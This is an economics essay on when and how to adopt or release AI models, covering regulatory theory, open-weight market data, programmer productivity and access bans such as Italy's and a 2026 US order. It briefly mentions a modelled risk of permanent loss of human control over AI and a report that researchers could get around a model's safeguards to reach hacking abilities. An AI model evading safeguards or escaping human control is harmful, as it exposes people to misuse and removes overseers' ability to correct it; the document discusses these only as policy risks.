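Most possible harms from AI fall well short of extinction, and society may discover them only gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when each sector of an economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

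gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would become known if it exists, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the damage done and the output that the old technology would have produced.

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that the new technology can cause a disaster and, if it can, a 5 percent chance of one each year. The chance of a disaster in the first year is therefore about 1 percent. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, and after 20 such years the estimated chance that it can cause one falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. In their model, the least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt the technology first and the most dangerous last. If the old technology improves by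 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth can justify slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay forfeits a smaller share of it. This result holds only if the damage is large. If the benefits would still exceed the damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

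The published example sets η at 50 percent. The table uses the same formula and the 2.6 percent growth rate to show how the best timing changes with η.

| Chance that a sector can't switch back | First sector adopts after | Last sector adopts after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 18 years | 43 years |
| 100% | 25 years | 53 years |

A society that can still withdraw a technology can therefore adopt it much earlier. Open release can raise η, because nobody can recall published weights, although law-abiding companies could still stop using them. If it raises η substantially, a cautious society has to wait longer and loses more growth. Private companies wouldn't necessarily wait that long, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning the new technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm, and letting companies in other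 sectors decide whether to adopt it.

Their theory assumes that society learns about harms at the same speed no matter how much it uses the technology. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that regulators learn from actual use. Faster adoption then generally reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger when society can reverse it. The two theories differ on whether to wait, but in both, being able to reverse adoption is a reason to move faster. Open release may help people find problems, because more people can examine and use the model, but it makes those problems harder to undo.

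### Limits on speed and on risk

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Both the company and the regulator learn about the technology as it grows and as time passes, but the company may know more. The company also cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants.

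The safest policy for such a regulator is to cap how far the technology can grow in each period, and to raise or hold the cap as evidence arrives. In the worst case, society does at least as well under this cap as under any other policy. A well-informed company might choose to stay below the cap, but on average this can only help society, because the company would be holding back in case bad news arrives. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace with a better one later.

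Limiting the use of a good technology delays its benefits to society. The delay is justified here because growth in use is irreversible, so holding back today keeps open the option of stopping at a low level later. If the regulator could reduce use after bad news, it would have less reason to limit growth in advance. The regulator must also be able to enforce the cap. Once a model's weights are public, the developer's compliance isn't enough, because other people can expand the model's use.

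A speed limit of this kind doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of a permanent loss of human control over AI below a ceiling, without delaying AI by more than a set time. In the paper, an AI laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and the laboratory divides it between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer.

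Gan takes the main numbers from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The regulator can delay development by up to 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up, so development can take up to 30 months.

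Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, and receives all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, the task takes more than 30 months and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Whether the regulator can guarantee both therefore depends on the productivity of safety research, which is unknown. The regulator could still guarantee the deadline by fixing how the laboratory divides its computing power, but the risk would then depend on how productive the research turned out to be.

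Gan also finds a policy that works when safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the same development work needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If safety research is as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of preparation are enough, and customers lose as little as 4.1 percent.

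These cost estimates assume that the laboratory obeys, and they account for a rival only through the 12-month limit. Publishing the leader's work could let a rival catch up sooner, which is the race problem that Bostrom raised in 2017. If a rival could catch up in three months instead of twelve, the laboratory would have 21 months for the same task, and safety research would have to be at least 82 percent as productive as assumed, instead of 57 percent.

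Safety work needn't delay AI if it uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026) estimates in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that giving up 11.5 percent of customers' services during the 18 months could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any advance in capability. Slowing capability research instead makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that this research would eventually free. If customers couldn't use much of that computing power, they lose little from a delay.

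### When nobody can stop

In most of these theories somebody can still slow or stop at least the next step. An invented example shows what that ability is worth. Suppose open release yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods and closed release yields 8. After the first period, the technology proves harmful with probability p. A closed developer then withdraws it and the second period yields nothing. An open developer can't withdraw it, and the world loses 200. The expected totals are:

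Open: 10 + 10(1 − p) − 200p = 20 − 210p

Closed: 8 + 8(1 − p) = 16 − 8p

Closed release is better once p exceeds 4/202, or about 2 percent. When p is 5 percent, open release is worth 9.5 and closed release is worth 15.6. More generally, if openness adds d to the benefit in each period and the loss is L, closed release is better when p exceeds 2d/(L + d).

| Extra benefit of openness per period | Loss of 20 | Loss of 50 | Loss of 200 | Loss of 2,000 |
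|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 33% | 15% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

The size of the loss matters most when people disagree about it by a factor of 100, as they often do about AI. The benefit of openness varies less. In the earlier illustration of prices and profits, publishing a model raised its total value by a third. The same increase here would add a benefit of about 2.7 per period, and with a loss of 200 the threshold would be 2.6 percent.

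Closed release has this advantage only if withdrawal works. Withdrawal may fail if someone has stolen the weights or if a rival has published a similar model. The threshold rises from 2 to 3.9 percent if withdrawal prevents the loss half the time, and to 18 percent if it does so one time in ten. If withdrawal never works, closed release is worse at every value of p, because users go without the extra benefits of openness and the world still suffers the same loss when the technology is harmful.

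A developer can also start with a closed model and publish it after the first period if it proves safe. This is worth 8 + 10(1 − p), or 18 − 10p, which is always better than staying closed and is better than publishing immediately when p exceeds 1 percent. The delay has value only if the developer can still decide not to publish, because a promise to publish after the first period even if the model proves unsafe is worth 18 − 210p, which is 2 less than publishing immediately.

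The danger must also be detectable during the first period, while the model is closed. Some harms may appear only after users remove a model's safeguards, which they can't easily do until it is published, so the developer would have to remove the safeguards itself and test for those harms before then.

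## Market data on what closed models cost users and open models cost developers

The examples so far have assumed what buyers pay and how they respond to prices. Real figures are scarce, because closed developers publish little about usage and nobody can count the open models running on private machines. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of open and closed models. It charges each supplier's price plus a fee of about 5 percent. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a word. In mid-2025, OpenRouter's customers mostly used closed models, even though they paid about six times as much per token for them as for open ones. By November 2026, customers used open-weight models for most of their tokens but still spent most of their money on closed ones.

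### The closed models' lead in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined OpenRouter's daily records for May to September 2025 with four measures of model ability. Three were tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, and the fourth came from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They estimate that OpenRouter handled no more than about 1 percent of the world's spending on API access.

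Closed models accounted for 79 percent of the tokens and 96 percent of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, while models from DeepSeek, the top-earning open developer, brought in $76,000. Over the summer, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, about eight times the $0.23 average for open models. In weekly comparisons, closed models cost about six times as much.

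Competition between hosting companies explains much of the low price of open models. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listed suppliers, all charging the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it.

Differences in ability were much smaller than differences in price. Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones on the science test. In the first half of 2024, an open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model on that test, and a year later it took 13. Nagle and Yue also found that open models had 63 to 88 percent less usage than closed models with similar prices and scores. That difference remains large but is not statistically significant when the calculation lets price and test scores relate to usage differently for open and closed models.

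### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue estimated how much users would save if they chose models only by price and test score. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher than a given closed model and cost less. If one existed, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it in their calculation. When several qualified, they tried picking the highest-scoring, the cheapest, or the one with the best ratio of score to price. They did this separately for each of the four measures.

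On average, 79 percent of closed-model tokens had a cheaper, higher-scoring open alternative. Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on both science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Switching would have cut the average price by 71 percent, from $1.72 to $0.50, and raised test scores by 14 percent.

Nagle and Yue extended this to the whole market by applying savings rates of 57.4, 70.6 and 80.0 percent to three estimates of global spending on API access in 2025. Their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion, or 70.6 percent of $35.1 billion. Their estimates range from $20.1 billion, using the lowest rate and smallest market, to $48.3 billion, using the highest rate and largest market.

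The $35.1 billion estimate is uncertain because $26.7 billion of it is extrapolated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies and put spending at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue drew an exponential curve through those two figures, which implies that spending grows tenfold a year and reaches $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025. Their appendix gives two other curves that fit the same two figures exactly. The table applies the 70.6 percent rate to all three curves and adds a case in which spending stopped growing in June.

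| Growth after mid-2025 | Market in 2025 | Users' saving |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (preferred) | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Power law | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Straight line | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| None | $16.8 billion | $11.9 billion |

Spending surely grew, so the last row is a lower bound. The other two market estimates, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, are higher than $35.1 billion, but they assume that OpenRouter's share of those two companies' business is typical of the whole market. A range of $12 billion to $25 billion seems a fair reading of the survey.

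Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed. If these users had moved to the cheapest closed models that scored at least as well, they would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole market, or 1.0 to 3.5 percent of total spending.

Open models took about 4.2 percent of spending, so the second result implies that their users would have paid only 24 to 84 percent more for closed models of similar ability, not six or eight times as much. Most of the price gap exists because customers of closed developers buy expensive models. If the same premium applied in the main calculation, suitable closed models would cost about $0.62 to $0.92 per million tokens, and users could get roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the saving without using an open model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some of the saving is available this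 way.

The reverse calculation may understate what open models are worth to buyers because it holds closed prices fixed. Companies such as Google may sell small models cheaply partly because free ones exist. If so, customers of closed developers also benefit from open models, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Why buyers stay with closed models

A higher score on one test doesn't make a model a good substitute. Nagle and Yue used the tests one at a time, so an open model could count as a replacement for a closed one by doing better on science questions, even if it was worse at programming. This matters because programming grew from 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half during 2025, according to Dataconomy. Two of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, which programmers used heavily, were among the main closed models that the study counted as having better and cheaper open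 alternatives. The study did include a programming test, but it consists of contest puzzles and doesn't measure whether a model can work through a large software project and change it without breaking something.

Moving to another model also costs money. Companies adjust their instructions, software and checks to a particular model, and have to redo much of this work when they switch. Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the $25 billion estimate doesn't subtract these costs. A large supplier may also give companies someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, which a small hosting company may not.

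Other reasons look more like mistakes or habit. Some buyers don't know that a cheaper model now outperforms the one they use, and a manager may feel safer choosing a famous supplier. Nagle told Eastwood that some companies believe an open model would expose their private data, although they can run one on their own machines. Better information could help with these problems, but not with the cost of switching or a real difference in reliability. Nagle and Yue can't separate the two kinds of reasons, so their estimate measures the value to buyers of all the unmeasured reasons for choosing closed models, and only an unknown part of it is waste.

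Even the wasted part is mostly a transfer between companies and users rather than a loss to the world. The calculation moves existing usage to cheaper models and adds no new usage, so almost all of the users' savings come out of the income of closed developers and their partners. The rest comes from lower computing costs, since some open models are cheaper to run. In the earlier illustration, by contrast, a third of the users' gain was new value from extra usage.

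The amount of new value depends on how strongly usage responds to price, and the estimates disagree. BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a summary of a 2025 OpenRouter study, estimates that a 10 percent price cut raises usage by only 0.5 to 0.7 percent. In Nagle and Yue's regressions, which control for openness and usually for test scores, a 10 percent lower price is associated with 6 to 12 percent more usage. New usage would add about 3 percent to the users' saving under the weak response, and about 74 percent if usage rose 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. Both studies compare models with each other, so the larger response partly reflects customers switching models, which adds much less value than new usage.

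### The shift to open-weight models in 2026

Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens changed little until the end of 2025. The investor Tunguz (2025) described it as stable at 22 to 25 percent, apart from a brief spike. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, shows it rising from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the last full week of November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

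| | Mid-2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of tokens | 21% | 73–78% |
| Open models' share of spending | 4% | just over 25% |
| Price of a closed token relative to an open one | 6 times | about 8–10 times |

The last row follows from the other two. The ratio for 2026 may be a little too high, because free tokens count towards usage but not spending. In early December 2026, the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was the ninth most used model in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Usage also changes quickly, and one Tencent model in the top ten had lost 65 percent of its tokens within a week. But there is little sign that the price gap has narrowed.

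The change seen on OpenRouter also occurred on Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, where open-weight models handled 56 percent of tokens in August 2026 (Kitson 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Both services attract software developers who are willing to try different models, so a large company with a direct contract may behave differently.

OpenRouter's growth came mostly from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. They accounted for 79 percent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 percent a year earlier. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at each step, and the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's. With that much text, a small difference in the price per token changes the bill substantially. Agent requests cost more per token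 than people's requests in January ($1.00 per million against $0.82) but much less in November ($0.12 against $0.41).

OpenRouter attributes the timing to ability as well as price. In early 2026, only a few developers had models that could do long tasks on their own, and open-weight models became good enough later that year. If that is right, many of the buyers who seemed to be overpaying in 2025 had a sound reason that did not show up in the tests.

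Customers also kept using closed models. OpenRouter's weekly tokens rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion over the year. Based on the open and closed shares of those totals, open-weight usage grew more than a hundredfold, from about 1.7 trillion tokens to 195 trillion, while closed usage grew about fifteenfold, from 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion. Total spending rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November, so spending on closed models must have risen at least sixfold. Some of this growth came from customers who had previously bought elsewhere. Still, cheap open models seem to have attracted much new work, which creates value without taking an equal amount from closed developers.

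Over the same months the average price on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), gives OpenRouter's breakdown of the fall. Caching, which lets a supplier charge less for text the model has recently read, accounted for 33 percent of it, and the move to open-weight models for 28 percent. A larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, accounted for 16 percent, and new models with lower launch prices for only about 3 percent.

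Caching also makes list prices a poorer guide to what customers pay. An average input token costs nearly eight times as much without caching as with it, so a supplier that caches well can be cheaper for running an agent than one with a lower list price. Nagle and Yue's method, which compares input token prices, would therefore be less reliable for 2026 than it was for 2025.

### How long a price gap lasts

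Launch prices explain little of the fall in the average price per token. However, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. A new model may cost as much per token as the last one but do much more, and a small model may soon match the old one at a far lower price.

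At that rate, a sixfold price gap equals about eight months of falling prices (ln 6 ÷ ln 13 = 0.70 years), and a tenfold gap about eleven. A company that needs a fixed level of ability and stays with closed models might wait eight to eleven months to pay what an open model costs today. This assumes that closed models of that ability get cheaper as fast as models in general. The rate also varies a lot between tests. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a graduate-level science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

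Falling prices make switching less attractive for such a company. Suppose its workload stays the same and its costs fall 13-fold a year whichever kind of model it uses. All its future spending then adds up to 4.7 months of spending at today's rate. A 71 percent discount saves 3.3 months' worth, so switching isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. With constant prices, the company would save 8.5 months' worth in the first year alone, which would justify a much more expensive switch.

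Many companies, though, move to stronger models as these come out, and Nagle and Yue found that prices within a family of models changed little from one version to the next. A buyer who always wants the best closed model pays the premium again with every generation. If a company uses more tokens as they get cheaper, its bill and the possible saving can also stay as large as before. The savings from open models therefore last longest for customers with growing workloads, such as those that run many agents.

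Because costs fall quickly, a closed developer can charge a high price for any one model only for a limited time. It has to recover that model's training costs before cheaper models catch up, and then train another.

### What publishing costs a developer

The reverse calculation for 2025 also gives a rough idea of the income open developers gave up. If they had all kept their models closed, none could easily have charged more than the price of the cheapest closed model of equal ability. Assuming that hosting companies charge about what the computing costs them, the developers would together have earned $350 million to $1.23 billion more in a year, or about half that if the market did not grow after June. One developer acting alone would have gained less than its share, because other open models would have held its price down.

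These amounts are small for a whole industry, given that training one leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, as Nagle and Yue note. Developers that were behind gave up little money by publishing their models, but they were unlikely to recover the cost of training whether they published or not. The sums are probably larger now. Open models accounted for just over a quarter of customer spending on OpenRouter in late 2026, and a premium of 24 to 84 percent on that would equal about 6 to 22 percent of the total.

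Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, use a two-stage model to study what companies expect in return. In the first stage, each company decides how open to make its AI model. In the second, outside developers choose which AI model to build on. A more open AI model may attract more developers, and the company gains from their work as in Habibi's theory, except that the benefit comes only with its next AI model.

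Jamison and Yu's data cover 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, all on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They measure adoption by how many developers built on each model in a given month. They score openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six marks, for the weights, the licence, information about the training data, technical documentation, how easy the model is to retrain, and how easy it is to run.

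Every model in the data receives the full score for its weights. The study therefore compares open-weight models with better or worse licences and documentation, and can't directly show what a company gains or loses by publishing weights. It also counts only developers who build on a model, not the many customers who use one as it is.

For most of these models, greater openness was associated with more adoption. At the median level of ability, a developer had about 48 percent higher odds of choosing a model if its openness score was 0.1 higher. This association weakens as ability rises and turns negative for the strongest models in the data. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most developers to run or retrain themselves, so a permissive licence helps them less.

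The study also compared 62 pairs of successive models. Having 100 more developers building on one model was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next model's ability, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median model scores 0.17. This is the study's most direct evidence of a knowledge spillover, but it is fairly weak because it is significant only at the 10 percent level and the calculation doesn't adjust for the date. Models improved and attracted more developers over these years anyway, which could produce the same pattern.

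The main finding is that the short-run benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. Jamison and Yu had no figures for either, since companies don't publish them. They inferred both from what companies did, by assuming that each company makes a model more open until the next small step would cost as much as it brings in:

φX₁ + νX₂ = κO

Here O is the openness score and κO is the cost of a small increase in openness, which rises with O. X₁ is the number of extra developers that the increase attracts, and φ is what each is worth to the company now. X₂ is the expected improvement in the next model, weighted by how good that model will be, and ν is what the improvement is worth. The researchers can estimate X₁ and X₂ from the data, but have to fit φ, ν and κ to the companies' choices.

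The data can't determine φ, ν and the cost all at once, so Jamison and Yu first assumed that φ is 2.5 and that the companies cared only about the short run, and estimated the cost that best explained their openness. They then held that cost fixed and estimated φ and ν together. This gave a φ of 0.03, about one eightieth of the value they had assumed. With φ that low, short-run benefits were much too small to cover the cost, and the long-run term made up most of the difference.

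The cost estimate assumes that φ is 2.5, but φ turns out to be 0.03, so the estimate is hard to trust. Repeating the two steps until the values agree doesn't work because the calculation is unstable. When Jamison and Yu started from 1 or 5 instead, φ again came out far below the starting value and the long-run term was still necessary. But the estimate of κ ranged from about 0.002 to 211, so "less than half" is not a measurement like the figures in a company's accounts.

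The long-run value could also include benefits unrelated to learning from outsiders. X₂ is X₁ multiplied by the next model's ability and some constants. Companies whose next models were good may have been more open because they wanted to recruit researchers, please a government or take business from a rival, and the calculation would count all of this as the value of future improvement. The study also leaves out competition with closed models, so it can't show how much income these companies expected to lose to OpenAI or Anthropic by publishing, or hoped to take from them.

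## Output with AI access and when access is cut off

If a government or a developer withheld an AI model, how much less people would produce depends mostly on what they could use instead. The cost of a restriction is the difference between what people would produce with the withheld model and with the best substitute still allowed. Prices and revenue don't measure this loss, only what people pay for models.

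### The substitute rule

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the United States. The best closed models add 3 percent to its output, and the best open ones would add 2.5 percent if used in their place. If the government bars the closed models, people switch to the open ones and the economy loses 0.5 percent of output, or $150 billion a year. If it bars both, the loss is $900 billion a year.

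In this example, barring only the open models does not reduce output as long as everyone can afford the closed ones, but it can transfer a lot of money from customers to closed developers. While open models are available, a closed developer can charge its customers at most $150 billion a year more than the open models would cost them. Without open models, a developer with no closed rivals could charge up to $900 billion, though competition would normally keep the price well below that.

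The percentages are invented, and the cost depends heavily on them. The table shows how the yearly cost of barring the closed models, in billions of dollars, changes with how much of the gain the substitute preserves.

| Gain from the best closed models | Substitute preserves 95% | Five sixths | Half | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of output | 15 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| 3% of output | 45 | 150 | 450 | 900 |
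| 10% of output | 150 | 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

The cost of a restriction depends on both how much AI adds to output and how much of that gain the substitute preserves. A loss of $150 billion could come from a large gain with an almost perfect substitute or from a small gain with a poor one. The loss can also fall very unevenly across users. If open models did everything that five sixths of users needed and nothing for the rest, the loss would still be $150 billion, but the remaining sixth would bear all of it.

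If a commitment to open release means people can count on strong open models next year, a later restriction on closed models will reduce output less, because people can switch to the open ones. The restriction will also prevent less harm, because someone who wants to misuse a model can switch too, once open models have caught up with the restricted ones.

### What AI adds to programmers' output

There are no reliable percentages yet for how much a whole economy's output changes when it gains or loses access to AI. Some of the best recent evidence comes from programmers, who took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

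In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its programmers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

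AI doesn't account for all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Only about 12 percentage points came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up as they used it more. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started, give increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Even so, 14 to 46 percent is a fair range for this company, which paid for unlimited use of AI tools and probably gained more than most.

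The extra output meant that each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Spending on the main AI tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic released three stronger models during the study, but none of the releases was followed by a measurably larger gain for AI users than for colleagues who worked without AI. This bears on the substitute rule, because if a new model adds little to what people can do with the previous one, losing it would reduce output only slightly. The comparison is weak, however, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release. The estimate for the first model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is consistent with an extra gain of anywhere from zero to nearly 40 percent.

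A pull request is also not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

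| Stage | Output with AI as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. In most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, more new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

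Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. People still have to review, test and release what AI writes, and extra code makes up poorly for a shortage of their time. A simplified version of their theory, with one human stage and invented equal weights, is:

Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code and H is the human work on it, both starting at 1. The exponents come from the study's estimate of how poorly code and human work substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26 percent, which is close to the most that adding code alone can achieve.

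Replacing a model that multiplies code by ten with one that multiplies it by five therefore lowers output by only about 0.2 percent, while losing AI altogether lowers it by 21 percent. This is a good reason to expect a fairly strong substitute to preserve most of AI's value, but the reasoning fails if the better model also helps with the human stage. If that model makes reviewing and testing 50 percent more productive and the substitute doesn't, switching to the substitute lowers output by a third.

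Estimating the effect on national output from such results takes more guesswork. If software work made up 3 percent of an economy and AI raised its final output by 30 percent, total output would rise by 0.9 percent. But neither study compares closed models with open ones, so they don't show whether barring closed models would reduce total output by half a percentage point or by almost nothing.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

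A sudden loss of access gives researchers a more direct test. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, because it saw no legal basis for collecting such data to train AI. The next day, OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT, which was then four months old. It restored access on 28 April after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

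Within three weeks of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) had compared the output of over 8,000 professional programmers in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely as before to release software, but their release rate then recovered. However, only 2.4 percent of these users released software on a typical day, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

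Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this study the following year with a larger version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant effect on whether Italians produced anything on a given day, though the estimate is consistent with anything from a 4 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or other open task), but only 1.4 percent of users closed one on a typical day.

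Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something rose by about 10 percent on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they found hard to spot, but ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The study used the age of a person's GitHub account as a rough measure of experience.

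During the ban, these programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool built for writing code. Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Many employers forbid such workarounds, so the ban probably affected people working in offices more than people working at home.

Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies that had many tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up against less exposed companies and similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The exposed companies' shares lost about 9 percent relative to the others during the ban, and shares in smaller and newer companies fell most. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

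A month of lost work is too little to explain the 9 percent fall in share value, so the fall doesn't measure lost output. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, earning nothing for four weeks would reduce their value by only about 0.5 percent. Investors may have expected further restrictions. Bertomeu and colleagues favor this explanation, partly because the exposed companies showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Unrelated bad news for the same companies could also explain the lack of recovery, although the comparison with similar firms makes that less likely.

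*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues), the later journal version, concentrates on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy used less AI, judging by software that detects AI-written text, and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Because both groups covered the same companies, this is probably better evidence of lost output than the share prices are.

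### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it shut off both models for every customer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

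Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department allowed some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Most customers therefore went without it for about 19 days.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published the order or its reasons. The fullest description is in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Commerce Department's letter cited national security and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the technology. Another US company had reportedly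 warned officials that researchers could get around the model's safeguards and access its hacking abilities. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weakness as narrow and argued that it didn't justify recalling such a widely used product. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce everything in the researchers' report. If so, the order prevented little harm, since anyone could already download a substitute. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

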